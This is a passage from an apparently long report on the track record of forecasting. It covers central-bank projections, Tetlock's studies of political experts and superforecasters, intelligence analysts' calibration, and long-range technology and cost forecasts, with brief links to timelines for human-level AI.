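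*Predicting Inflation* (2010) compared economists' inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a "no change" forecast that had a probability range around it. It found that the economists were clearly more accurate for the current quarter, but that the no-change forecast was about as good after that. Much of the economists' advantage seems to come from working out what is already happening, which official statistics show only after a delay.

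It isn't always clear whether a published long-range number is a forecast. Officials at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publish projections for several years ahead. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, point out that the middle projection for inflation two or three years ahead is almost always very close to 2%, the Fed's target. They think it states what officials want and contains almost no information about what will happen. The direction of its errors also changes. Inflation was mostly below 2% in the 2010s and far above it in 2021 and 2022, so a correction based on the 2010s would have made the projections for 2021 and 2022 worse.

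Forecast errors for growth and inflation rose sharply during the pandemic, according to Liberty Street Economics. In December 2020, Fed officials' median projection for 2021 inflation was 1.8%, but actual inflation was above 5%. Private economists' average stated uncertainty about growth doubled in 2020, but their uncertainty about inflation barely increased, even as prices rose rapidly.

Some forecasting errors after 2020 were too pessimistic. In October 2022, economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal gave a 63% average chance of a US recession within a year, and none came. This shows that economists will sometimes publicly predict a recession, even if a false alarm may hurt them, but one such forecast can't show that they were badly calibrated.

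Critics have used this record to argue that the Fed should publish less. In *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, Hoffman (2026) sides with the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, who doubts the value of the chart showing where officials expect interest rates to go. Steil also objects that officials who publish forecasts of their own decisions may vote to make them come true. The Federal Reserve (2026) was still publishing its projections in September.

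### How the Fed builds error bands from past mistakes

Alongside its projections, the Fed publishes a measure of how wrong such projections have usually been. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) explains the method. Fed economists collect forecasts from the past twenty years, made by Fed officials and staff, other government bodies and private economists. For each horizon, such as next year or the year after, they calculate each forecaster's root mean squared error, which measures the size of a typical error, and then average the results across forecasters.

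The band extends one typical error above and below the officials' middle projection. If officials expect 2% growth next year and past forecasts at that horizon typically missed by 1.5 points, the band would run from 0.5% to 3.5%. If errors are symmetrical around zero, the band should contain the outcome about 70% of the time.

This method uses past errors to set the width of the forecast range, without moving its centre. Reifschneider and Tulip found that past errors were roughly consistent with unbiased forecasts and with ranges that contain the outcome 70% of the time, but they say their tests were probably too weak to detect moderate departures from either.

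The Fed could instead ask officials how wide the bands should be, or simulate many possible futures with a computer model of the economy. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer past errors because they show how forecasters performed under real conditions, without the hindsight that benefits a model built afterwards. Officials still add their own judgement by saying whether they think uncertainty is higher or lower than the historical average. From late 2007 to early 2013, a large majority said it was higher for growth and unemployment.

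Pooling forecasters makes sense only if they are about equally accurate. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the differences were small, but Steil and Schuster say the Fed has been systematically worse than private forecasters at predicting inflation. If Steil and Schuster are right, bands based partly on private forecasts are too narrow for the Fed's own projections.

The larger weakness is that the bands depend on which twenty years of errors they are built from. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook from Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2007) gave an earlier version of these estimates in November 2007, after two unusually calm decades and one month before a severe recession began. By 2017, the typical errors for growth, unemployment and interest rates were considerably larger because they now included the crisis. The typical errors for inflation had hardly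 changed, and a few years later inflation rose far more than forecasters expected. Bands built from past errors correct the overprecision of people who ignore their own record, but they can't allow for a kind of surprise that the record doesn't contain.

The method also needs many forecasts at the same horizon, with known outcomes. Economists have enough of these for growth two years ahead, but forecasters of human-level AI don't have enough at any horizon.

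## How accurate are political and geopolitical forecasts?

Political experts get less useful feedback than economists. Nobody publishes a quarterly score for predictions about coups and elections, and most pundits give no probabilities to check, so researchers have had to collect forecasts themselves. In the largest study of experts, predictions one to five years ahead were often little better than guessing. Later studies found that volunteers and government analysts were well calibrated, though they mostly forecast less than a year ahead. Most of the evidence on forecasts more than five years ahead comes from one small study.

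### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Philip Tetlock ran the study of experts from 1984 to 2004 and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved some forecasting. They typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience, according to Collins. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* puts the total at about 28,000 predictions. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives 82,361, which is apparently the number of separate probabilities, about three per prediction.

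For most questions, the experts divided ten points among the three outcomes. For example, the outcomes for a country's growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. For a government at the next election, they might be losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position.

The experts were barely more accurate than a forecaster who assigned equal odds to all three outcomes. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past, and much worse than formal statistical models. They were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields answering the same questions. Collins concludes that knowing a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

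In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. About 27% of the events they considered "sure things" failed to happen, and about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did happen.

The experts' overconfidence in this study is a reason to make their extreme probabilities less extreme. They also did worse than simple rules, which is a reason to rely less on experts and more on the recent trend. Neither correction necessarily favours later dates, and where recent change has been fast, extrapolating the trend predicts more fast change.

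### Single-theory and many-theory thinkers

The experts' accuracy depended little on their experience or field, but it did depend on their style of thinking. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale from hedgehog to fox, named after an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory and apply it confidently to new subjects, while foxes combine many partial explanations and distrust grand schemes. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. The hedgehogs included free-marketeers and socialists, optimists and pessimists, so the content of their theories didn't explain the difference.

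Foxes were also better at changing their minds. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds implied, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Experts whose predictions had failed often said that the predicted event had nearly happened, or that they had made the right mistake because it was better to be safe. Hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses.

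Both types tended to calculate the odds as if their own view of the world were certainly correct. Suppose a coup is 90% likely if an expert's theory is right and 40% likely if it is wrong, and there is a 30% chance that it is wrong. The expert should then put the chance of a coup at 75% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%). An expert who skips this step can be overconfident even after applying the theory correctly.

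Averaging helped the hedgehogs most. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Much of their error must have been in different directions and cancelled out, so shifting every hedgehog's forecast the same way wouldn't have fixed it.

Foxes inflated their probabilities more than other experts did when a question was split into detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them to give probabilities to many detailed scenarios that covered the same possibilities. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes. Even when scaled back to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'. People who can imagine many paths to an outcome seem to give each path too much probability.

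### What does the chimpanzee joke leave out?

Newspapers summarized the study with a joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. The British politician Michael Gove cited the findings during the Brexit debate as grounds for doubting experts. Tetlock had used the chimpanzee comparison himself, but came to regret how people interpreted it.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner restate the result more carefully, saying that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts did best on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance on questions about three to five years ahead.

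Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, add that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. But they deny that the original study showed experts were no better than chimpanzees, or that it showed forecasting beyond three to five years was futile. The main study's questions covered at most the next five years, so it couldn't test longer forecasts.

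Tetlock's study also measured the experts' ordinary performance. He had promised them anonymity to get their cooperation, and they had no prize to win or public ranking to worry about. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the experts therefore had little incentive to do their best. Many of the answers were probably quick guesses, although that doesn't explain why experts did no better in the fields they knew well.

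### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock could test forecasters under better conditions when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, nearly all of them graduates.

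IARPA tried to leave out any question whose answer it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Most questions resolved within a year, and over the first three years questions stayed open for an average of 114 days. Volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked and saw their Brier scores on a public ranking.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about an hour and taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. After each year, the project moved the most accurate 2% of volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

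*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports average scores from the tournament's second year at different points while questions were open. The scores use Brier's original scale, on which always answering 50% to yes/no questions scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
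| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone were only slightly more accurate than someone giving even odds. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last, when much of the answer was often already visible.

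Training and teamwork probably caused the gains attributed to them, because forecasters were assigned to them at random. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because they were the best performers to begin with, but also worked with other strong forecasters and knew that the project had singled them out. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck explains little of their lead. These results concern geopolitics and don't settle how good superforecasters are on AI questions.

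Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimate how much each of the project's methods contributed. Better recruitment accounted for roughly 10% of the project's advantage over the forecasters in rival groups. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. The largest gain, about 35%, came from using a better formula than a plain average to combine the forecasts. These percentages are based on different comparisons, so they can't be added up.

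The formula gave less weight to old forecasts and pushed the average further from 50%. Suppose three people each have a different piece of evidence that a treaty will pass, and each says 70%. Someone who knew all three pieces would be more than 70% sure, so the plain average is too low. A group's average can therefore be underconfident even if its members' own forecasts are overconfident, and a correction that improves one may make the other less accurate. The project's best formula was on the right side of 50% for 86% of its daily forecasts.

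Forecasters in one multiyear geopolitical competition were only slightly overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. Forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely an average probability of 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for trained people working in teams.

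Extreme forecasts were less reliable. When people gave an outcome a 95% chance, it happened 90% of the time, but when they claimed to be certain, it happened only 84% of the time. The worst of these extreme forecasts were made soon after a question opened. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence for the following year, but people with three years' experience in the tournament were calibrated about as well as people with one year's. Forecasters who considered themselves more expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate.

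Moore and colleagues compare this calibration to that of weather forecasters. They also note that the volunteers' Brier score in a question's last week was close to that of next-day rain forecasts. That comparison is less impressive, because the questions were easiest by then. The half-million forecasts also cover only 344 questions, so many people were responding to the same events. Even so, the study shows that political forecasts can be well calibrated when the questions are precise, the horizon is a few months and the forecasts are scored.

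### Are intelligence analysts well calibrated?

Canadian intelligence analysts forecast accurately in their normal work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave numerical probabilities, and two outside experts later judged whether the predicted events had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

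The average Brier score was 0.074 on the yes/no scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. It breaks down as follows:

0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

Discrimination can't exceed uncertainty, so the Canadian analysts achieved about 76% of the maximum, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Tetlock's study. The analysts were also underconfident, by about 8 percentage points on average.

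Easy questions may explain much of the difference. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, and one gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. IARPA wanted questions with less predictable answers. The uncertainty of 0.240 means that "yes" and "no" outcomes were fairly evenly balanced, but that doesn't make the questions hard. For example, a forecast that two old enemies will go on distrusting each other counts as a "yes" when nothing changes.

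Mandel and Barnes reply that the forecasts their coders rated as harder were more underconfident, whereas most research finds that people are underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. This is a fair argument that easy questions didn't cause the underconfidence, but it doesn't show that the analysts would have matched their 94% on the tournament's questions. In Policy Options, they acknowledge that people who are usually right have little room to be overconfident.

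Mandel and Barnes also left out the roughly one-fifth of numerical forecasts that had ambiguous outcomes, as well as forecasts that used only vague words such as "could". Adding either group back with middling values raised the Brier score to no more than 0.097, so these exclusions don't explain the forecasts' accuracy.

Accountability is one plausible explanation for the difference. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously, while the Canadian analysts had to defend each judgment to a manager, and often to colleagues, before it reached senior officials. Mandel and Barnes think this encouraged caution, especially on important questions.

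They then corrected the underconfidence with a formula that makes each probability *f* more extreme:

new probability = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

If *a* is 1, the forecasts stay the same. The best value for these forecasts was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. This adjustment cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. But Mandel and Barnes chose the value to fit the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records. The same adjustment would have made the forecasts of Tetlock's experts even more overconfident.

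National security officials who answered quick surveys performed much more like Tetlock's experts, or worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were about as overconfident as members of the public who took one of the same surveys online.

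Most of the survey questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO countries spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Officials made similar errors on the questions about future events. But the officials answered 30 to 40 questions from intuition, whereas the Canadian analysts were writing reports. Two minutes of training noticeably reduced the officials' overconfidence, so their poor scores may reflect a lack of practice with probabilities more than the limits of political knowledge.

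Smaller studies of real intelligence forecasts give mixed results. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes two of them. In one, 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and improved over the years. In the other, by Stastny and Lehner, 99 US forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

Forecasts written in words rather than numbers are hard to score. Stastny and Lehner had readers estimate the probabilities that intelligence reports implied, then compared those estimates with forecasts from an internal prediction market. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on their study, argues that the estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The scores may therefore have reflected the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

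People can be overconfident that human-level AI will come soon or that it will take a long time. Overconfidence like the officials' would be a reason to lower a forecast that gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by some date, but also to raise a forecast of 5%.

### Forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts. The last of the 25-year questions could be scored in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues picked two subjects that change slowly: which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which countries' borders would change through secession or disputes with neighbours. They left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious.

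The table gives Brier scores on the yes/no scale. The "no change" column shows the score of someone who gave every change a 0% chance.

| Subject and horizon | Share of cases with a change | "No change" | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
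| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons made clearly more accurate 10- and 25-year forecasts than educated non-specialists. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, against 52% from the non-specialists, and 9% to countries that didn't, against 13%. Specialists on borders and secession had no advantage over anyone else.

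As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because more changes happen over a longer period. A tougher baseline is a forecaster who knew in advance how common changes would be, but not where they would happen. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error score was about half that baseline's 0.10, while on borders everyone scored only slightly better than the baseline's 0.17.

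The errors didn't consistently go in one direction. In the 25-year study, forecasters on average overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, at both 5 and 25 years. This differs from the pattern Tetlock described to Knowledge at Wharton, in which people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. These results don't justify a general rule for moving long-range forecasts earlier or later.

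Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including 4 classed as nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. Participants rated their own expertise and spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, which is much too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all answers were zero.

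The small number of events limits the evidence even more. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The statistical tests treat each country at each forecast horizon as a separate case, though Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled several of these cases at once. The specialists' advantage may well be real, but it is less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

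### Radical sceptics and moderate meliorists

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the results to set out a debate between two camps. Radical sceptics think that long-range political forecasting is futile. They argue that small events can change the course of history, that nobody can measure those events well enough to predict this, and that apparent foresight is luck. Tetlock and Gardner give an example that fits this view. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after the police humiliated him, and the protests that followed grew into the Arab Spring. Observers could have said in any year for decades that the region was close to upheaval.

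Moderate meliorists accept that such shocks happen but argue that many political systems also contain forces that restore stability. If they are right, some subjects should stay predictable for longer than others, and people who understand the causes should forecast those subjects more accurately.

Both camps can find support in the 25-year study. Sceptics can point out that specialists had no advantage on borders, which made up more than half of the questions, that the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and that the period was fairly calm. Meliorists can reply that the nuclear specialists' lead remained when the researchers counted only the hardest cases, and when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb. They can also explain why specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders, since building a bomb, unlike secession, depends on well-understood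 engineering.

The nuclear results are evidence against the sceptics' strongest claim, that nobody can do better than a simple baseline over such periods, but they can't show how many other subjects are like nuclear weapons in this respect. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues want both camps to state, before the next study, how large an advantage they expect specialists to have and how far a different result would change their minds. Long-range technology forecasts offer another test of the same disagreement.

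Luck is hardest to rule out when a forecast concerns a single event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, while the non-specialists gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse with the same reasoning. The arrival of human-level AI will also be a single event.

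### How small yearly risks add up

The 25-year study also tested whether people's forecasts for different horizons fitted together. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *f*. The chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so the chance that the event happens at least once is:

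P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high because it counts a century with two wars twice. Averaging them gives 1%, which ignores the length of the period.

The same calculation works for longer periods. Someone who gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in the next five years should say 36% for ten years and 67% for twenty-five, if the risk stays constant. When forecasters in the study started from a five-year figure of 10% or more, their later figures were mostly lower than this formula gives. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. But low later figures aren't necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster may have good reason to think the risk will fall.

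An AI timeline can be built from yearly chances in the same way. At a constant 1% a year, the median arrival date is 69 years away, and at 5% it is about 14 years away. The chance will probably vary with investment and technical progress, but the formula still works if each year has its own *f*. The formula can also reveal a mistake that neither shifting nor widening the timeline describes, where someone might judge the next five years well but raise the probability too slowly after that. Correcting this would move probability from the distant future or "never" to the years just after those five, without changing the chance of human-level AI within the five years.

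## How accurate are forecasts of new technology and its adoption?

Of the forecasts that researchers have checked, long-range technology forecasts probably resemble AI timelines most, because many of them give a date for something that doesn't exist yet. Their success rates range from 14% to 76%, largely because researchers define success differently. The errors have gone in both directions. Futurists in the 1960s expected many inventions too early, while energy modellers in the 2010s expected solar power to get cheaper much more slowly than it did.

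A technology forecast can concern an invention, its cost or its adoption, and can be right about one but wrong about another. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. Engineers had built some by 2010, so a forecast that flying cars would exist by then came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

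In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half arrived in time. About 80% of the predictions in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health and aerospace. Albright attributes the difference to computing power already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

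*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how eight judges with industrial or academic experience rated each prediction from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for an absurdity. About 45% of the predictions passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or better. The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted. But the futurist Andy Hines got a similar result when he scored the same list alone, judging that 49% were clearly fulfilled by 2000 and another 25% were close.

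Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. That might just mean they thought most of the innovations had a good chance. But Muehlhauser points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave those odds as high as about 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred were even more likely. On that reading, they were much worse calibrated than Tetlock's political experts, who were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% sure.

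This record isn't good evidence that futurists expect technology too early. Every item on the list was a prediction that something would happen by 2000, so the only possible mistake was to be too early. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success, and the list left out any that Kahn and Wiener never thought of.

The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, makes a less formal comparison, which could have shown either too much optimism or too little. He argues that someone in 1966 who extrapolated the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have underestimated only electronics. If he is right, even a baseline forecast that past trends would continue was too optimistic in most fields.

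Older predictions were about as inaccurate. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

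### Forecasts that gave a date

Mullins's study compares predicted dates with actual ones, so it can show whether forecasts were too early or too late. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned it. Mullins collected forecasts for at least ten years ahead from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them, including 128 about technology. A forecast counted as a success if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

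By this rule, 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, and 37% of those about technology. Mullins estimates that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. Extrapolating numerical trends worked best, with a 48% success rate, while forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

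Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing rests on weak evidence. The statistical test checked only whether any method was worse than guessing, and failing to find one doesn't prove that they were all better. The experts' success rate was also lower than that of the random guesses.

The predicted dates show no strong bias toward being too early or too late. Mullins's main analysis includes 236 forecasts whose event eventually happened, on average about a year before the predicted date. Of the 58 expert forecasts in the analysis, 19 were of events that had happened when Mullins checked, and those events came about six years before the predicted dates on average. Most of the other 39 forecasts were presumably too early. Moving all the experts' dates six years earlier would therefore have improved the 19 on average but made most of the 39 worse.

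An earlier study by the same team, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. It suggests that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's later data don't support the claim about experts. Only about a third of the expert forecasts had come true, even ignoring errors in timing, compared with two-thirds of those that extrapolated numerical trends.

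### Military technology in 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five authors or groups writing between 1991 and 2000, one of whom was a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. This matches Albright's finding that forecasters did best on computers and communication.

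The test was lenient in some ways. A forecast counted as true if any technologically developed country had tested a complete working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as on engineering. They also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge. But they made the test stricter by removing the forecasters' caveats, treating "possible if research goes well" as "will exist".

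The table compares the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti quote the figure for Fye et al., which covers forecasts 11 or more years ahead.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from 1967 | Judges rated it a good prediction that came true by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye et al. | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Date error of at most 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
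| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Same rule | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s | A working system by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

Kott and Perconti note that their result is far higher than the 14%, but the two aren't comparable. They counted a forecast as a success even if the weapon arrived ten years early, which would usually have been a failure under the 30% rule. Their method therefore can't show that forecasters expected weapons later than they arrived. They also acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. They consider such a miss just as serious as a false prediction, because it can leave an army facing a weapon it never prepared for.

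The 30% rule allows an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year one. So although Mullins found similar success rates at all horizons beyond ten years, the errors didn't necessarily stay the same size.

### Why are old forecasts hard to score?

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes the problems he found in this study and others like it. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, one from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a chess computer would qualify. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. They also often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Few studies include a convincing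 baseline.

People who debate long-range forecasting also tend to pick examples that support their side, either a few prescient forecasts or a few ridiculous ones. Taking every usable forecast from a report, as Mullins tried to do, avoids some of this selection, but someone still has to choose the reports.

Turning every forecast into a date created further errors in Mullins's study. In 1975, NASA described the antennas it would have in 1985. The study counted this as a 13-year error because the antennas already existed in 1972. Another forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Both cases make forecasters look as if they predicted changes too late, so even the finding that errors were balanced is uncertain.

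A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who grades the predictions. According to Hines, the inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 78% of his own predictions as exactly right. The blogger Dan Luu graded Kurzweil strictly and put his accuracy at 7%. The two may not have scored the same predictions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Wright's law

Cost forecasts are easier to score, because prices are numbers that people record at the time. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed share each time its cumulative production doubles. If that share is 20%, a device that costs $100 today will cost $80 when the total number ever made has doubled, and $64 when it has doubled again. In general:

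cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − share)ⁿ

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In its generalised version, cost falls by a fixed share each year, regardless of production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies by using data up to a past date to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. If production doubles at regular intervals, the two laws make the same prediction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

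Using Wright's law to predict the cost in a particular year also requires forecasting adoption. If production of the $100 device doubles every two years, the device will cost about $41 after eight years, but if production doubles only every four years, it will cost $64. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, projects that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, but only if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year.

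The law is also less reliable for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasters can predict quite different costs from the same learning rate, depending on whether they assume that experience in one country or with one design helps all the others.

### How trend errors become error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use past mistakes to work out how wide a cost forecast should be. They start from the generalised Moore's law and add a random shock each year:

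log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + shock

Using logarithms turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. The forecast extends the average change seen over the past *m* years. It can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the average change that the forecaster measured was itself partly luck. If the typical shock has size *K*, and the shocks are independent, the variance of the error after *T* years is:

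*K*² × (*T* + *T*²/*m*)

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. The second grows faster because a slightly wrong slope puts the forecast further off every year. If shocks are typically about 10% and the forecaster has 20 years of data, a forecast 5 years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction, and a forecast 20 years ahead by a factor of about 1.9.

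Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data for 53 technologies. They had to adjust it because shocks persisted to some extent from one year to the next. After this adjustment, and after scaling for each technology's volatility, the errors fitted a single distribution. A forecaster with a short record for one technology can therefore use data from many others. Some of the 53 trends changed abruptly, and the errors include those cases. For solar panels, the method gave only about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013.

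This procedure widens a forecast's range but keeps its centre on the trend, just as the Fed's error bands stay centred on its officials' projection. It works for solar panels because their price has a long history. Forecasters of human-level AI can measure trends in computing power or benchmark scores, but they don't know what value of either would amount to human-level AI.

Price trends vary widely between technologies. After inflation, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, and electricity from US nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, nuclear experts' cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three.

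### Did energy experts do better than trend lines?

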